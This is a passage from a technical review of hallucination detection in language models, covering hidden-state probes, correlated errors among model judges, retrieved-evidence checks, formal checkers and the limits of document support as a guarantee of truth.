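The two probes do well on HaluBench and no better than chance on RAGTruth. The benchmarks measure different things. For RAGTruth, human experts labeled whether each answer was faithful to the passages a search system found. HaluBench's labels come from an automated judge, so a probe may partly learn that judge's labeling patterns. Wording alone also reaches 0.77 on HaluBench, which suggests that the 0.91 is not all due to the model's internal states. On TruthfulQA, the probes do only slightly better than wording alone.

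Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own results include a probe that scored 0.78. The probe measures how much hidden states vary across ten answers. If that score is right, detecting hallucinations on RAGTruth is less hopeless than they suggest.

Probes also transfer badly from one set of questions to another. In a separate test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained the DRIFT probe on HaluBench, and it scored 0.80 on HaluBench but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked true answers as more suspect than false ones. The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.73. Yona and colleagues cite similar failures as evidence that models may have no general internal marker of truth. But transfer could also be poor if such a marker exists and current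 probes detect some easier signal instead.

A trained probe also isn't a pure single-source detector, because it learns from outside labels. On HaluBench, no detector that worked without such labels scored above 0.68. With labels, a probe can learn to recognize that the model is guessing at a stranger's birthday, but it can't learn which guess happens to be right.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how the results change with size. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests of 12 models on TruthfulQA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored from 0.63 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B. On HaluBench, the probe scored 0.90 and 0.89 for the same two models. In Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B, although it was more accurate overall.

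Mason and Anand repeated their entropy test on five more models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, even though the providers supplied probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step. The AUROC here again measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of commercial models, so most of the evidence on these models comes from their answers and probabilities. The results in earlier sections for GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-6-sol resemble those for small models. The models' own signals catch some errors but miss others that the models repeat or make with high confidence.

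In Huang and colleagues' tests, token entropy caught some of the confident errors that repeated questioning missed, but users who see only text can't check it.

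## What a second source of information adds

Adding a signal to a detector helps only if it carries information about the truth that the detector doesn't already have. Let Y be the truth of a statement, Z₁ the signal already in use and Z₂ the new one. The information in the two signals together is

I(Y; Z₁, Z₂) = I(Y; Z₁) + I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is how much Z₂ reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, once Z₁ is known. Z₂ is useful only if this term is positive. The term is zero exactly when, among statements with the same value of Z₁, Z₂ has the same distribution for true statements as for false ones. By the data-processing inequality, it is always zero if Z₂ is computed from Z₁ alone.

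The new signal can help without being accurate, or even informative by itself. Suppose a judge skims a random subset of answers and reads the rest carefully. An observer can't use a log of the skimmed answers alone to tell which answers are true, but can use it to decide how far to trust each verdict. Conversely, a highly accurate second judge adds nothing if its verdicts always match the first judge's.

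Suppose judge A checks 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true and 200 false. It accepts 90% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones, so it accepts 720 true answers and 20 false ones. The probability that an accepted answer is false is therefore 20/740, or 2.7%, down from 20% before the check. How much a second judge B with the same error rates adds depends on how often A and B make errors on the same answers.

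Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for this overlap. If the judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false statements, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula gives the share of true answers that both judges wrongly reject. The table shows the results for three levels of correlation, assuming ρ is the same for both kinds of error.

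| Judge B's errors | True answers both accept | False answers both accept | False share of answers both accept | Information B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of A's | 648 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.17 bits |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 670 | 7 | 1.1% | 0.09 bits |
| Identical to A's | 720 | 20 | 2.7% | 0 bits |

Judge A alone provides 0.36 bits of information. If B's errors are independent of A's and B rejects an answer that A accepted, the probability that the answer is false goes back up to 20%. If B repeats A's errors, the two never disagree, and a user should be no more confident after two approvals than after one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, B still adds more than half of what it would add if they were independent.

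### A second language model

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% expected by chance). Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would produce some agreement above chance. But agreement was also higher between models from the same company, between models with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

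A judge model that compares another model's answer with its own will approve any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Later studies found that models' errors also overlap strongly in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation may come from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong in the same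 direction.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the average correlation between judges into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which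 people disagree.

Correlations between the errors of pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. Now suppose instead that either exactly one model or all three are wrong on each question, and that the four possible combinations are equally common. The errors of any two models are still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong on one question in four.

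*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. All the models also failed on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options. A vote among the models can't produce the right answer in these cases, because no model gave it. But if the models give different wrong answers, their disagreement can still warn of an error.

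Shared training data is a plausible reason for much of the overlap. Suppose 5% of false statements are misconceptions so common on the web that every model accepts them, and each model also accepts 5% of the remaining falsehoods independently. Each model then accepts about 10% of all falsehoods. If all their errors were independent, two models would both accept about 1% of falsehoods. In this example they both accept about 5.2%, and nine models would still all accept about 5%. Kim and colleagues didn't test the effect of training data directly, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

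A second model can still expose errors that only the first makes, such as a mistake about a fact that the second retained. It can also expose guesses, as when the three chatbots gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. It can't expose a falsehood that both models learned.

Choosing the second model from another family helped little in Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open-weight models, which used classifiers trained on each model's hidden states as judges. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the term p₁p₂ in the formula above depends only on how accurate the judges are, so a less accurate judge from another family can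 easily cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

An observer can detect some shared errors without outside labels by checking whether the judges contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues give judges pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two judges see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the observer can be certain that they share an error in those 6. In the other 4, at least one judge rejects the true claim. If both reject it, the observer can't distinguish their verdicts from those of two judges who are both right.

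Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee more than these 6 errors from unlabeled verdicts. The proof is a version of the two-world argument. If we swap which claim in a pair is true, a shared error can become correct agreement while every verdict stays the same.

### Retrieved evidence

A document can supply facts that no model learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Scientist QA to test how much this helps. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist and names two candidates. Most of the description fits both, but one fact rules out one of them. For example, if the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, the answer is Fermi.

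The next experiment tested ways to detect wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Six detectors that used repeated answers or hidden states had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.66. On the questions where the model knew the relevant facts about both candidates, the best of the six reached 0.73. Another detector received both scientists' full profiles after the model had answered and compared the candidates against them. It had an AUROC of 0.987 on the full set, and a one-sided version of the check had an AUROC of 0.81.

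Hu and colleagues warn against using this comparison to rank the methods, because the detectors had different information. The profiles are also an unusually good source because the questions come from them. The evidence is therefore always relevant and agrees with the answer key, which is rarely true of evidence from a web search.

Detectors can also score higher than 0.73 using the model's own signals. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that removes words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the candidates changes. In one example, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The description mentions the label Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and says the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway, perhaps because it associates him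 more strongly with the label.

The detector finds an influential word or phrase, removes it and retests the remaining ones. If the original answer was wrong, removing a misleading phrase often moves the right candidate answer into first place. Removing the decisive phrase behind a right answer tends to leave no candidate clearly ahead. A classifier trained on labeled answers converts these changes into a score.

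| Detector for Llama-3.1-8B's answers | Questions where the model knew the facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the six detectors without profiles | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Removing words from the question | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Comparison with both profiles | 0.93 | 0.99 |

When the model knew the facts, the profiles gave hardly any advantage over the best use of the model's own signals. The advantage was much larger on the full set, which includes questions about facts the model didn't know. We would expect this from the condition for a useful second source, because a document adds most when the weights don't contain the fact.

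Tong and colleagues also sort errors into four types and match each to a kind of detector. The last two columns show how common each type was on Scientist QA and on TriviaQA, the set of general-knowledge questions.

| Type of error | Suggested detector | Scientist QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Uncertainty or hidden states, or a document that has the fact | 43% | 37% |
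| The model has learned a falsehood | Outside evidence | 5% | 48% |
| The model knows the fact, but the question triggers another association | Removing words | 35% | 11% |
| The model's reasoning varies between attempts | Uncertainty or hidden states | 15% | 2% |

Outside evidence should help most when a model has learned a falsehood, because the model may repeat it consistently and with high confidence. But the measured results fit the scheme only loosely. On TriviaQA, where learned falsehoods were the most common type, removing words had an AUROC of 0.95, while the evidence check had only 0.82. Tong and colleagues assigned the types after the fact, using different rules for each benchmark, so the percentages are rough.

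The evidence check was close to useless on two benchmarks that require calculation, where redoing the calculation is usually a better way to check an answer than looking for a document about it. Its AUROC was 0.51 to 0.56 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.53 to 0.60 on DROP, whose questions require counting or calculating from a passage. Detectors based on hidden states did much better on both.

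### Calculators, running code and proof assistants

Some statements can be decided outside the model by following fixed rules. For example, a calculator can determine whether 572 is less than 120,523. The result doesn't depend on what the model learned, so the model's misconceptions don't affect it.

Strictly speaking, the calculator provides no new information about the world. The two-world argument requires one world where the statement is true and another where it is false, but 572 is less than 120,523 in every possible world. The text of the statement already determines the answer, and the formulas for mutual information assume an observer who can compute anything that follows from the text. The calculator does the computation that a real observer may be unable to do, so its result can add a great deal beyond what the model's confidence score provides, since that score is only a rough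 guide to whether a sum is right.

What a checker can decide depends on its type:

- A calculator covers numerical claims that are fully spelled out. It can confirm that 12 × 7 = 84, but not that a word problem called for multiplying 12 by 7.
- Running a program shows what it does on the inputs someone tries. If the program stops, that settles whether it stops on that input. If it is still running after an hour, the question remains open. Passing a hundred tests also doesn't guarantee that it will pass the next one.
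- A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a formal proof. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms and definitions. If it rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true, and no program can decide every mathematical statement.

A proof assistant also can't check whether a formal theorem matches its English description, and it doesn't check informal conclusions, such as the last step of Mason and Anand's argument.

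Automatic grading is not always a formal check. Chen graded programs by running them, but graded mathematics answers by comparing them with an answer key, a document that can contain mistakes. Similarly, a program that looks up Adam Kalai's birthday in a database can run correctly and still return the wrong date if the database is wrong.

### Support by a document

Formal checkers can't check most factual claims, so detectors often test whether a document supports an answer. *Grounding Probes* does this with an observer model that reads the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The method averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the words of the answer. A simple classifier, trained on 15,090 human-labeled answers, then estimates the probability that the answer contains something the passages don't support.

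On 2,700 test answers from six models, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 with the smallest observer and 0.894 with the largest. Averaging the probe's score with that of a detector that marks unsupported phrases raised the AUROC to 0.924. When the researchers asked the same observers whether anything in the answer was unsupported, the AUROC was 0.418 to 0.728. They used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the gap, but the hidden states evidently contained information that was missing from the observers' verdicts.

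The overall figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance because they pool answers from six models with very different error rates, which makes good and bad answers easier to separate. Within each model's answers, the largest observer had an average AUROC of 0.857, and for GPT-4 it was 0.811. Leaving one model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, but the probe did less well on unfamiliar material. On HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

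All these results measure support by the passages, not truth about the world.

Karpowicz has a theorem about what this kind of evidence can certify. Let E be a set of evidence that someone outside the model has approved, and let E* be everything that follows from E by permitted steps of reasoning. An answer has support if every claim it makes belongs to E*. The theorem has four parts:

1. Whether an answer has support depends only on its claims and on E*, not on the truth.
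2. A program can check for support if the answer makes finitely many claims and the program can decide whether any given claim belongs to E*.
3. A certifier that works for every possible answer must have enough information to determine all of E*.
4. Support and truth are logically independent.

Part 1 follows from the definition of support. Part 2 holds because the program can check the claims one at a time. Part 3 holds because we could use the certifier's verdicts on single-claim answers to determine exactly what E* contains.

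Part 4 needs one example of a false answer that has support and one of a true answer that lacks it. The document that gives the wrong boiling point for water at altitude provides the first. For the second, Karpowicz imagines a question about the capital of Australia, where the approved documents cover the country's population and largest cities but not its government. A model that answers "Canberra" from memory is right, but the documents don't support its answer.

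The theorem is correct, but it relies heavily on its assumptions. Part 2 assumes that a program can decide what follows from the evidence, which is reasonable for a small database with simple rules. For ordinary prose, someone has to split the answer into claims and judge whether the passages imply each one, and no exact procedure for this exists. Even in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, no program can decide in every case whether one statement follows from others. The probes above only approximate the check that part 2 describes.

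The certifier can meet the requirement in Part 3 by keeping the documents and working out what it needs for each answer, without a list of everything the evidence implies. A certifier for a limited range of questions may need only part of E*.

The supported falsehood in part 4 is possible only if E* contains a false claim. If all the evidence is accurate and every permitted step of reasoning is valid, E* contains no falsehoods, and support guarantees truth. Support can therefore certify truth only for someone who already has good reason to trust the evidence. The theorem's measure of error also penalizes omissions, so a true and supported answer can still have a positive "hallucination cost" if it is incomplete.

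### Wrong, silent and copied sources

In practice, support from a second source usually makes an answer more likely to be true but doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 answers were true and 200 were false. Suppose a document collection supports 85% of the true answers and has no information on the rest. It also contains a few mistakes, which support 2% of the false answers.

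| | True answers | False answers | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 680 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Unsupported | 120 | 196 | 62% |

Accepting only supported answers works well here, but it rejects 120 true ones. A detector that flags answers as false because the collection has no information on them will be wrong about more than a third of the answers it flags. Missing information is stronger evidence that an answer is false when the collection is complete, as a university's list of its own dissertations might be.

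Sources can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues note that some of their answers may change as scientists receive new honors or move to other positions. A detector that relies on an old profile could then reject a correct answer.

Contamination by model output is a harder problem because it destroys the independence that made the source useful. If websites publish models' inventions and the collection absorbs them, the collection might support 20% of the false answers instead of 2%. The 720 supported answers would then include 40 falsehoods, or 5.6%, about nine times the previous share. A page that copies the model's answer also copies any error in it, so ten such pages are no better as evidence than one.

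An operator could restrict the search to pages written before the model existed, since those can't contain text copied from it. But the model may have learned from the same pages. If it learned a false answer from a mistake in one of them, the detector would cite that page as support.
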